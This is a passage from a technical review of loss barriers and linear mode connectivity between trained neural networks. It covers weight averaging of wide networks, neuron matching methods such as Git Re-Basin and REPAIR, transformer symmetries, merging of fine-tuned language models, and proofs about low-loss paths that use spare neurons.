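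Part of the initial rise in the barrier could come from better solutions, with no change at the midpoint between them. A barrier in error cannot be much larger than the difference between the error of guessing and the error of the solutions. Suppose two narrow networks each misclassify 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images. If the network halfway between them only guesses, its error is about 90%, so the barrier is about 0.30. When wider networks fit every training image, a midpoint that only guesses gives a barrier of 0.90. The later fall must come from the midpoint network classifying more training images correctly, because the solutions' training error is already near zero and can hardly change.

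The same limit lowers barriers on test data, where Entezari and colleagues found smaller barriers, especially on hard tasks. VGG-16 misclassifies 47% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so its barrier in test error can be at most about 0.52, compared with 0.99 in training error. The smaller barrier doesn't mean that the midpoint network is better. On MNIST and SVHN, where test error is lower, the test barrier also rises and then falls as networks widen.

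They also repeated the width comparison on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% to 80% of the training images random labels. In the fully connected networks, the barrier still rose and then fell as width increased, and was slightly higher when more labels were random. So the fall happens even when most of what these networks learn is memorised noise.

### Averaging much wider networks

Ito and colleagues found that two independently trained deep networks can be averaged without first reordering their neurons, if the networks are wide enough. Until 2025, the usual view was that this reordering was necessary. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and on small images of clothing, widening each layer from 512 neurons to 8,192. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used VGG-11 at up to 16× the standard width and ResNet-20 at up to 32×. A 32× ResNet-20 has about a thousand times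 as many weights as the standard one.

All results were measured on test data and averaged over three pairs of networks in each setting. As width increased, the accuracy of the merged network, whose weights are the average of the two originals' weights, rose steadily until it was close to theirs. Its test loss remained clearly higher than theirs until the merged network was recalibrated.

Recalibration multiplies all of a network's class scores (logits) by one positive number, which changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. Ito and colleagues fitted this number for each network on 20% of the test images and computed the loss on the other 80%. Using test images for this probably did little harm, because a single number fitted to thousands of images can hardly overfit.

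After calibration, the barrier in test loss shrank as the networks got wider, and the barriers in test loss and test accuracy were both close to zero in the widest networks. On CIFAR-100, the barriers also shrank with each increase in width.

A low calibrated barrier is a weaker result than linear mode connectivity in the usual sense, because the ordinary loss still rises along the straight line, but it is a stronger result than a low path barrier. In a network with an ordinary final layer, multiplying the scores by a constant is the same as multiplying that layer's weights and biases by the constant. Each calibrated network is therefore a point in weight space, and together these points form a path with low test loss that is straight except for the scale of the final layer.

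Ito and colleagues also randomly shuffled the neurons within both networks before averaging the two networks. At large widths, the merged network kept its high accuracy, so the result did not depend on the two networks happening to have their neurons in a similar order.

### How one network can contain two

The toy networks from the first section show how this can work. Their task was to output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. With two neurons each, the weights of networks A and B cancelled at the midpoint between them, and the linear barrier was 1. With four neurons each, network A can use the first two, with incoming weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 1, 0, 0), and network B can use the last two, with incoming weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and outgoing weights (0, 0, 1, 1).

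Halfway between the two solutions, the incoming weights are (½, −½, ½, −½) and the outgoing weights are all ½. Each half of the merged network computes $\tfrac14|x|$, so the whole network computes $\tfrac12|x|$. Nothing cancels, but the output is half the correct size, which gives a loss of ¼. Doubling the output removes the barrier.

This works because the working neurons of A and B are in different places, which is more likely in a wide layer. If each network's two working neurons were in random places among four, the two networks would have no working places in common one time in six. With 100 places, this would happen 96% of the time.

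Ito and colleagues describe the general pattern as layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. It holds if, at every layer $\ell$ and for every blend of the two networks,

$$f_\ell\big(x;\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)=\alpha^{\ell}f_\ell(x;\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)^{\ell}f_\ell(x;\theta_B),$$

where $f_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. The merged network then carries both networks' signals side by side, and each signal gets weaker with every layer.

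They prove that two conditions are enough for this in networks without constant terms. The first, weak additivity of the ReLU, means that blending the two networks' signals before the ReLU gives the same result as blending them after it. The second, reciprocal orthogonality, means that each network's weights give zero when applied to the other network's signal.

The proof goes layer by layer. At the midpoint, both networks read the same input, so the first layer receives the average of the two signals. By weak additivity, its output is $\tfrac12(a_1+b_1)$, where $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the outputs of A and B at layer $\ell$. The second layer applies the averaged weights:

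$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(a_1+b_1)=\tfrac14\big(W_Aa_1+W_Bb_1+W_Ab_1+W_Ba_1\big).$$

The last two terms are interference between the networks, and reciprocal orthogonality makes them zero. The ReLU then acts on the remaining two terms separately, which leaves $\tfrac14(a_2+b_2)$. Every further layer repeats the step and adds another factor of ½.

After four layers, the merged network's logits are $\tfrac1{16}(a_4+b_4)$, which is one eighth of the average of the two networks' logits. Dividing by 8 doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the merged network predicts the same labels as an ensemble that averages the two networks' logits. But its loss is much higher. Suppose there are ten classes and both networks give the right class a score of 8 and every other class 0. Each network gives the right class a probability of 99.7% and has a loss of 0.003. The merged network gives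 the right class a score of 1 and a probability of 23%, and has a loss of 1.46. Multiplying its logits by 8 brings the loss back to 0.003.

Away from the midpoint, one network quickly dominates. At $\alpha=\tfrac34$ with four layers, the coefficients on A and B are 81/256 and 1/256, so the merged network is almost entirely A with smaller logits.

### Why width helps

Some of the weak additivity comes simply from high dimension. Ito and colleagues prove that for two random Gaussian vectors with many entries, applying the ReLU to their sum gives nearly the same direction as adding them after the ReLU. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, approaches

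$$\frac{3/4+1/\pi}{\sqrt{1+1/\pi}}\approx0.93.$$

The wide trained networks had values above 0.93, so dimension doesn't fully explain the result. Most neurons in these networks received almost no signal, and as width grew, the strongly active neurons of the two networks overlapped less. Where only one network is active, the ReLU has no signals from two networks to mix, as in the toy example.

To test reciprocal orthogonality, Ito and colleagues measured how strongly a layer's weights respond to the other network's signal relative to their own network's signal. This ratio fell as the networks widened in every layer except the first, where both networks receive the same input.

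Ito and colleagues explain both conditions by the low rank of the weights. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output, and in wide trained networks it is small relative to the width. If a matrix responds to 100 random directions out of 1,000, it picks up about a tenth of the squared length of an unrelated signal, and if it responds to 100 out of 10,000, about a hundredth. The researchers acknowledge that low rank alone doesn't force individual neurons to be silent, but low rank and silent neurons occurred together in their experiments.

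The mechanism fits the measurements well but not perfectly. In the widest networks, the merged network's logits pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's. The signal also shrank exponentially with depth in the fully connected networks, as predicted, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation rescales the signal in each channel to a standard size. Adding skip connections or batch normalisation to the fully connected networks lowered their barriers without changing reciprocal orthogonality much, so this condition cannot explain every difference between architectures.

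Flatter minima are a competing explanation. Ito and colleagues moved a trained network in a random direction by the full distance between two solutions, and in wide networks this hardly changed test accuracy or test loss. But a random step of fixed length changes each weight less when there are more weights, so this result is weak evidence that the landscape is flat in the particular direction that leads to another solution. If the landscape were flat along the line between the two solutions, the merged network would need no recalibration.

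### The role of weight decay

The effect depends heavily on weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Ito and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.003 for their main results. When they lowered it to 0.0001, a common setting for ResNets, large barriers appeared in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The layerwise pattern failed in the deeper layers, and neither weak additivity nor reciprocal orthogonality held.

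A sentence in their appendix states the reverse, that smaller weight decay gives smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts these experiments and the argument about rank.

Weight decay pushes a network to silence unneeded neurons, which would leave room for a second network. But it also changes the size of the weights and the distance between solutions. Ito and colleagues varied rank only through weight decay, so their experiments don't isolate low rank as the cause.

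The barriers also depend on the optimiser. Networks trained with Sophia, which uses estimates of the curvature, had better test accuracy and loss than those trained with the standard methods, but the barriers between them were higher. These barriers fell with width but remained clearly above zero in every case except the fully connected network on MNIST. Ito and colleagues kept the weight decay at 0.003 and did not retune the other settings, so a different configuration might lower the barriers.

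### Why the two studies disagree about deep networks

Both studies found that the linear barrier can fall with width in fully connected networks. In deep convolutional networks, Entezari and colleagues found no fall, but Ito and colleagues found a large one.

Calibration probably doesn't explain the disagreement, although it is the most visible difference between the two results. If Entezari and colleagues measured barriers in training error, as they appear to have done, rescaling the logits would not change those barriers. The difference between training and test data isn't enough to explain the disagreement either, because midpoint networks that only guess on their own training images would not be accurate on new ones.

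Width is a more likely reason. The widest VGG-16 that Entezari and colleagues tested had 128 channels, and their widest ResNet-18 had 256. A standard ResNet-20 starts with 16 channels, so at 32× it has 512 in its first layers and more in later ones. If the barrier in deep networks falls only at such widths, the networks Entezari and colleagues tested would have been too narrow to show it. Small amounts of interference could also build up from layer to layer, which would explain why deeper networks need more width.

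They also trained their shallow networks without weight decay, and the barriers still fell. According to Ito and colleagues, the lack of weight decay should be enough to keep barriers high in deep networks. A network with one hidden layer has only one place where the two signals can interfere before the output, so weight decay may matter less there.

Batch normalisation may also matter, because it relies on stored averages of each channel's signal. These are wrong for a merged network, whose signals are usually weaker than those of either original. Ito and colleagues recomputed them from the training data after merging. Entezari and colleagues do not describe such a step, and their printed code averages every stored number. With the wrong averages, the signal in a deep network can fade until the network's constant terms determine the output, and the network may then give nearly the same answer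 for every image. This would produce chance-level error at the midpoint even if the weights were compatible.

Greater width and stronger weight decay together probably reconcile the conflicting results, but nobody has tested this directly. One could test it by training VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at several widths, with and without strong weight decay, and measuring the error at the midpoint with and without recomputed averages.

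The evidence for the effect in deep networks also comes mainly from one research group. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) confirm that the earlier result needed very wide networks, such as ones with 8,192 neurons per layer or a 16× VGG-11. This is not an independent replication, because Ito led both studies. They mainly aim to produce the same separation between the two networks at smaller widths by choosing the order of the neurons. They also point out that adding the two networks' weights instead of averaging them keeps the signal from shrinking when the layerwise pattern holds.

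## What changes when the neurons of the two networks are matched first?

Matching the neurons of two networks before averaging their weights greatly lowers the loss barrier along the straight line between them, and can remove it in very wide image classifiers. Almost all the barriers below are aligned linear barriers, so each is an upper bound.

### The conjecture and its indirect test

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the neurons of most solutions found by training can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of these solutions. The many separate basins of the landscape would then be copies of a single one. The conjecture applies only above some minimum width, which they don't specify, so a high barrier between narrow networks does not contradict it. They leave out the rescaling of ReLU neurons because training tends to produce balanced weights,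 whereas it is equally likely to produce any order of the neurons.

The conjecture requires each network to have a single neuron order that gives low barriers with all the others. This is a stronger condition than a low barrier between two matched networks. If networks B and C have each been matched to A, for example, there may still be a barrier between B and C. Most experiments test only pairs of networks.

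Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing to search for good neuron orders, trying random changes and keeping those that lowered the training error of the averaged network. When they searched for the orders of five networks at once, the barriers hardly fell. The search worked better with only two networks, especially shallow ones on MNIST and SVHN, but it made little difference in deeper networks.

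A failed search doesn't refute the conjecture, because the search may have missed a good order. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has about $10^{3498}$ possible orders of its neurons, too many to check them all. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width.

Entezari and colleagues therefore also tested the conjecture indirectly. They made copies of one trained network by randomly shuffling its neurons. Undoing the shuffle turns any copy back into the original, so these copies satisfy the conjecture by construction. They then compared the barriers between copies with the barriers between independently trained networks, using more than 3,000 trained networks. In shallow networks, the plain linear barrier on training data changed with width and depth in almost the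 same way in both groups. The barriers also looked alike after the search. In VGG and ResNet, the search failed even on the shuffled copies, for which a perfect order exists.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Before matching, the barrier mostly reflects interference between unrelated neurons that share a position, and shuffling one network's neurons causes this interference just as well as training a second network. If the average of two deep networks performs at chance, the barrier is the same whether or not reordering neurons could remove it. The same resemblance could therefore appear even if no reordering would remove the barrier between separately trained networks.

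### Matching neurons by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with a method that usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Their weight matching looks for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights:

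$$\min_{\pi}\|\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\|^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\max_{\pi}\;\theta_A\cdot\pi(\theta_B).$$

With one hidden layer, matching the neurons is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job when the value of every pairing is known. Fast algorithms can solve such problems exactly.

For example, two networks might each have one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The table below labels each hidden neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights, and each entry is the value of matching two neurons. Matching (3, 1) with (3, 3) has a value of 3×3 + 1×3 = 12.

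| | B's neuron (3, 3) | B's neuron (3, 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's neuron (3, 1) | 12 | 10 |
| A's neuron (1, 2) | 9 | 5 |

Taking the highest value first gives 12 and leaves 5, for a total of 17. The other assignment is better, with a total of 10 + 9 = 19. It pairs A's neuron (3, 1) with the identical neuron in B and reduces the squared distance between the two networks from 9 to 5. B's neuron (3, 3) has high values with both of A's neurons only because its weights are large.

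Deeper networks are harder, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. The value of pairing two neurons then depends on the order of the neurons in the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, and that even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best total is out of reach for an efficient algorithm. Their method holds every layer fixed except one and solves the assignment problem for that layer:

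$$\max_{P_\ell}\Big\langle P_\ell,\;W^A_\ell P_{\ell-1}(W^B_\ell)^\top+(W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1}W^B_{\ell+1}\Big\rangle.$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the weights into layer $\ell$, $P_\ell$ is a matrix that encodes the order of that layer's neurons, and the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones. The algorithm visits the layers in random order and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, because the total never falls and the number of possible neuron orders is finite, but the match it finds may not be the best one.

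Weight matching uses neither data nor the loss. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried two other methods. Pairing neurons that respond alike to the training examples worked about as well as weight matching. Learning an order for the neurons by directly lowering the loss at the midpoint gave the lowest barriers but needed far more computation.

### How the matched barrier changes with width

On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at a range of widths and matched the neurons in pairs of networks by their weights. They report loss barriers without separating training from test data. After matching, a barrier remained at standard width, but it shrank as the networks widened. The widest ResNets had no barrier, which was the first such result for independently trained ResNets. Ito and colleagues give the width this required for ResNet-20 as 32× the standard. The VGG-16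 experiments stopped short of 8× because a network that wide did not fit in the GPU's memory.

On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues expect wider networks to do better there, because harder data should need more capacity.

They offer two explanations for the barriers in narrow networks. Their matching methods may miss good orders that exist, or narrow networks may be related by some symmetry other than reordering. They lean towards the view that reordering is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a neuron in one network might correspond to a mixture of several neurons in the other, which no reordering can express.

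The result also depends on training. Early in the training of fully connected networks, a barrier remained even after matching, and it disappeared only gradually as training went on. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight line of low loss. These solutions show that width and architecture alone can't guarantee such a line, but they don't contradict the conjecture, which covers only the solutions that training finds.

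### Why averaged networks lose their signal

Even well-matched deep networks often fail when averaged. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced much of the failure to a fading signal, which they call variance collapse. Suppose two matched neurons in the first layer have inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with variance $v$ across the training images and with correlation $\rho$. The averaged neuron receives $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$, and the variance of this is

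$$\frac{v+v+2\rho v}{4}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,v.$$

Perfectly matched neurons have a correlation of $\rho=1$ and lose no variance when averaged. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging them leaves 70% of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but if every layer lost 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the variance had fallen to almost nothing by the last layers. The neurons there gave nearly the same output for every image, so the network could hardly tell the images apart.

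The correlation of 0.4 also weakens the indirect test of the conjecture. If the two networks were shuffled copies of one network, putting the neurons in the right order would bring every correlation to 1. Independently trained networks therefore differ from shuffled copies in a way that the barriers before matching did not show.

REPAIR restores the signal by rescaling and shifting the input of each neuron in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two originals. Estimating these corrections takes about 5,000 training images. The corrections can then be absorbed into the weights, so the architecture doesn't change. In networks with batch normalisation after every convolution, correcting only the outputs of the convolutions is the same as recomputing the stored averages. Ito and colleagues recomputed them, but Entezari and colleagues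 did not describe doing so.

The table shows the test accuracy of the network halfway between two matched originals.

| Network | Dataset | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8×, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8×, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
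| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 were 95.5% accurate, so the correction left a barrier of about 1.5 points in test error. On ImageNet, the barrier for ResNet-50 fell from 76 points to 20.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the original networks. Their results therefore support a looser version of the conjecture, which also allows the scale of each neuron to be adjusted.

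### Is the effect of width an artefact?

The barrier that remains after matching depends partly on the type of normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the signal separately for each input, so a loss of variance in one layer doesn't carry over fully to the next. Batch normalisation uses stored averages, so it doesn't limit the loss in this way. Jordan and colleagues point out that the ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation, which is unusual for this architecture and slightly lowers its accuracy. This would explain why Ainsworth and colleagues could remove the barrier, while Singh and Jaggi still had a barrier of 16 points in 2020 after using a strong matching method on standard ResNets.

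The width at which a barrier seems to vanish therefore depends on the normalisation. Someone who tested only ResNet-20s with batch normalisation at 8× width, and made no correction, would conclude that the networks were much too narrow for the barrier to vanish. The corrected figure for the same matched networks is 94.4%, so nearly all of that barrier came from the fading signal.

But width still matters after the correction. Jordan and colleagues varied the width of 10-layer fully connected networks from 32 to 2,048 neurons, and of ResNet-20 from 1× to 16×, on four image datasets. In every case, the corrected barrier in accuracy fell as the networks widened. At 16×, the barrier in loss was below 0.05 for ResNet-20 with either kind of normalisation. On ImageNet, doubling the width of ResNet-50 lowered the corrected barrier from 20.1 to 12.9 points of test error. The original networks had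 an accuracy of about 77% at both widths, so a change in their accuracy can't explain the lower barrier.

The effect of depth, by contrast, seems to come largely from the fading signal. Without correction, the barrier between matched VGG networks grew as depth increased from 11 to 19 layers, but correcting the signal kept it small and roughly constant.

It is harder to know how much of the width effect comes from the matching. According to Ito and colleagues, the usual explanation for why matching needs wide networks is that a wider layer has more possible orders of its neurons, and so a better chance that one of them gives a low barrier. But they also found that very wide networks can be averaged without any matching, which suggests that width also reduces interference between unrelated neurons. And since no one can find the best order for a realistic deep network, part of the barrier in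 narrow networks could remain because the search missed a better order.

### A small rise near the ends of the line

The linear barrier depends only on the worst point of the line, and other points can be better than the original networks. *BUMP* describes how test accuracy rises near both ends of the aligned line. The researchers trained 100 ResNet-20s with layer normalisation on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths and matched them in 50 pairs. They moved each network a short way towards its partner, such as a tenth of the way at 16× width, and chose the distance using only training data.

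| Width | Change in test accuracy, matched pairs (points) | Change in test accuracy, unmatched pairs (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4× | +0.053 | −0.041 |
| 8× | +0.118 | −0.041 |
| 16× | +0.181 | −0.073 |

The gain from matching was negligible at 1× and 2× width, where a large barrier remained after matching. It was also smaller at 32× than at 16×, so the gain doesn't always grow with width.

These effects are tiny. A gain of 0.181 points is about 18 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation across networks was 0.137 points at 16×, and at 4× it was larger than the average gain. The averages over 100 networks are still clear, and moving the same distance in a random direction barely changed accuracy.

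The gain doesn't seem to come from copying the partner's answers. At 16×, the short step corrected about 60 images per network and introduced errors on about 40 others. The new answer matched the partner's first choice on about 41 of the corrected images, but it also matched the first choice of an unrelated third network on about 39. When a network's answer changed, it usually switched to what had been its own second choice. The researchers suggest that moving towards the partner acts as an informed kind of regularisation, which sharpens the network's own decisions.

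This finding concerns networks blended after training, so it can't explain why wide networks have low test error before blending.

### Transformers have more symmetries

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because their weights can change in many more ways without affecting the function. In an attention layer, the influence of one token on another depends on two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $U$,

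$$(W_QU)\,(W_KU^{-\top})^\top=W_QUU^{-1}W_K^\top=W_QW_K^\top,$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same attention. There is similar freedom in the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. With a common type of normalisation called RMSNorm, one can rotate this vector and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads it.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these symmetries to match small transformers trained from different random starts. They tested vision transformers on CIFAR and a six-layer version of the language model GPT-2 on text from books. The table gives the linear barrier in test loss.

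| Matching method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| By activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| By weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods train the transformation to lower the loss of blends of the two networks' weights near the midpoint. This is a fair way to look for a straight path of low loss between the networks, because every allowed transformation leaves the network's function unchanged. Most of the improvement over weight matching came from small changes to the rotation of the residual stream, while the orders of the neurons and attention heads hardly changed.

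For the vision transformers, the barrier disappeared with only 256 numbers in the residual stream. This favours Ainsworth and colleagues' second explanation for narrow networks, that symmetries other than reordering matter, at least in transformers. The language model still had a barrier of 0.41, so the merged model gave the correct token about a third less probability, on a geometric average.

Theus and colleagues connected vision transformers of widths 256 and 512 by embedding the narrower network in the larger space. The loss rose near the narrower network, and only blends weighted towards the wider one had no barrier. They did not measure how the barrier changes with width.

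Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, trained transformers from different starting weights and matched their attention heads and feed-forward neurons. When every layer started from fresh random weights, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the matched networks only on small datasets. It did not stay low on ImageNet or on three large text collections, whichever random seeds and attention-head orders they tried. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for linear mode connectivity.

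Their experiments can't settle this because, as they note, nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer or can check that a given match is the best one. The matching procedure they describe also does not rotate the residual stream, a step that made a large difference for Theus and colleagues. And since dataset and model size changed together, a failure on large datasets does not show that larger models are harder to connect.

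Tran and colleagues found straight, low-loss paths between networks much more reliably when they reinitialized only some layers, such as the first attention layer, and froze the rest. Those networks share all their frozen weights, so this result is weak evidence about independently trained networks.

Mixture-of-experts models contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each contributes. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that under mild conditions the gate adds just two symmetries. One can reorder the experts together with their gate weights, or shift all the gate's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the shares it assigns. They report linear mode connectivity after matching the experts in models that use every expert, models that use only a few for each input, and models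 with a shared expert. These results are not evidence about width, because adding experts is different from adding neurons to a layer.

### Merging models that share a pretrained start

In practice, developers usually merge large language models by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model and averaging their weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) separates this case from the matching of independently trained networks, because copies that share their early training can often be joined by a straight line of low loss without matching. Reports do not always make this difference obvious. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that the two ImageNet ResNet-50s that Garipov and colleagues connected in 2018 were both fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

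Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how such merging changes with model size. They took language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and fine-tuned nine copies of each on different subjects, such as algebra, biology and code. They merged these copies in thousands of combinations and measured the cross-entropy loss on new text. For a model with $N$ weights and $k$ merged copies, the average loss followed

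$$L(N,k)=L_*+BN^{-\beta}+\frac{A_0N^{-\gamma}}{k+b},$$

where the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms give the loss that remains however many copies are merged, and the last gives the part that merging more copies can remove.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, meaning that the merged model has a lower loss and needs fewer copies to come close to its limit. With all nine copies merged, the loss fell from 0.739 for the smallest model to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Larger models have a lower loss even without merging, so this fall does not show that a barrier has shrunk. Most of the improvement with size was in the first two terms, while the last term was small and changed little.

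Their results suggest that these models had no barrier to begin with. Under plain averaging, $k = 1$ gives a single model and $k = 2$ gives the midpoint between two. The average loss generally fell from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ in both small and large models, so the midpoint was better, on average, than the two models it came from. Even the small models therefore had no average barrier at the midpoint that greater size could remove.

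## What is proved about paths between any two good solutions?

A theorem can guarantee that a low-loss path exists between every pair of solutions, even when a path search can miss it. The theorems below concern path barriers in either training loss or expected loss over the whole data distribution. None of them bounds a linear barrier or a barrier in classification error. Most of the proofs use a spare neuron to rearrange the network's other neurons without raising the loss.

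### What one spare neuron can do

Draxler and colleagues explain the idea with the XOR problem, in which a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Two neurons in the first hidden layer are enough, because each draws a straight line across the plane of inputs and the two lines together separate the classes. Swapping the two neurons gives a second perfect network, but every path between the two networks passes through parameter settings that misclassify at least one of the four inputs.

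With a third, spare neuron, the first two can be swapped without raising the loss. The third neuron takes over the second's role, so the second can take over the first's. The first then takes over the second's old role from the third, which is spare again.

These moves leave the network's output unchanged for two reasons. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. And if two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so we can add one's outgoing weight to the other's and set the first to zero. The table shows the whole swap for the toy task from the first section, which was to output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1.

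| Step | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start (network A) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Neuron 3 copies neuron 2 | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Neuron 2 hands over its outgoing weight | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Neuron 2 copies neuron 1 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Neuron 1 hands over its outgoing weight | (1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Neuron 1 copies neuron 3 | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |
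| Neuron 3 hands over its outgoing weight | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Neuron 3 returns to zero (network B) | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The network computes $|x|$ throughout, so the loss stays at zero along all seven straight pieces of the path.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, extend this to networks of any depth. They assume that there is a smallest network with zero training loss and its solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons. If this smallest network has one hidden layer of $r$ neurons, it has $r!$ isolated zero-loss solutions with barriers between them. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins these solutions into one connected set, so the path barrier between them drops to zero.

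They also count the flat pieces that make up this set in two-layer networks. With $r=2$ and one spare neuron, there are 12 pieces. The spare neuron is idle in six of them, one for each order of the three neurons, and duplicates one of the two working neurons in the other six. With $r=3$ and one spare neuron, there are 60 pieces.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and it only connects different versions of a single solution. It doesn't connect the solutions of two training runs if they fit the same examples with different functions. Şimşek and colleagues prove that all perfect solutions are versions of a single one if the data cover every possible input, but only for activation functions that meet a technical condition, which the standard sigmoid does not. For finite data, they cite an example by Kuditipudi and colleagues in which an overparameterised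 ReLU network still has isolated global minima.

One spare neuron does little to help training find a global minimum. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a network of four hidden neurons and trained wider networks on it from 50 random starts. With five hidden neurons, only some of the runs reached a global minimum, although the global minima were already connected. With 45 hidden neurons, the runs consistently reached one.

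Their explanation involves critical points, where the slope is zero but the loss is not. Every critical point of a network that is too narrow reappears many times in a wider one, because the wider network can duplicate neurons in many ways. Suppose the smallest perfect network has 30 neurons. With 31 neurons, each critical point of the 29-neuron network produces about seven times as many flat pieces as there are pieces with zero loss. With 300 neurons, the pieces from all the narrower networks together number less than 0.004% of those with zero loss, provided the narrower networks do not have too many distinct critical points. These counts don't measure how much of weight space leads training to each kind of piece, so they only suggest why the narrow networks fail.

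### Making spare neurons by merging

A trained network may have no idle neuron, and then any path that swaps two of its neurons may have to pass through high loss. Freeman and Bruna give an example with two hidden neurons and inputs that fall into two tight clusters in the plane. If the clusters are tight enough, the network and its swapped copy can both have arbitrarily small loss. But swapping the neurons swaps two rows of a 2×2 weight matrix, which reverses the sign of its determinant. On any path between the two networks, the determinant must therefore pass through zero, where the two incoming weight vectors lie along the same line and the loss is at least ½.

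They extend the example to any architecture by using a network's own outputs as the targets. If the network needs every neuron to produce those outputs, no zero-loss path connects it to copies of itself with the neurons reordered. A guarantee that covers every data distribution therefore has to allow some rise in the loss, and their main theorem bounds that rise for wide networks.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden ReLU layer and one output. The loss is the expected squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the outgoing weights, and each neuron's incoming weight vector has length at most 1. The proof builds a path between any two solutions, A and B, whose losses are at or below a ceiling $\lambda$.

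1. Keep A's incoming weights fixed and move its outgoing weights in a straight line to their best values. The output depends linearly on the outgoing weights, so the loss is convex in them and never exceeds the higher of its two values at the ends of the line.
2. Find neurons whose incoming weights point in nearly the same direction and merge them, until $l$ of the $m$ neurons are idle.
3. Give the idle neurons the incoming weights of a reference network, which is the best possible network with $l$ neurons. This changes nothing, because they are idle.
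4. Move the outgoing weights in a straight line from the merged version of A to the reference network. The loss is again convex along this line.
5. Do the same for B, and join the two paths at the reference network.

The loss along the path is at most the largest of $\lambda$, the losses of the two merged networks and the loss of the reference network, plus a small term for turning the neurons. Choosing $l$ involves a trade-off because a larger reference network fits the data better but requires more merging.

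Merging two neurons changes the output only slightly when their incoming weight vectors point in nearly the same direction. Suppose two neurons have incoming vectors of length 1 that point 3 degrees apart, with outgoing weights 0.4 and 0.3. Replacing them with one neuron with outgoing weight 0.7 changes the output by at most about 0.016 for any input of length 1.

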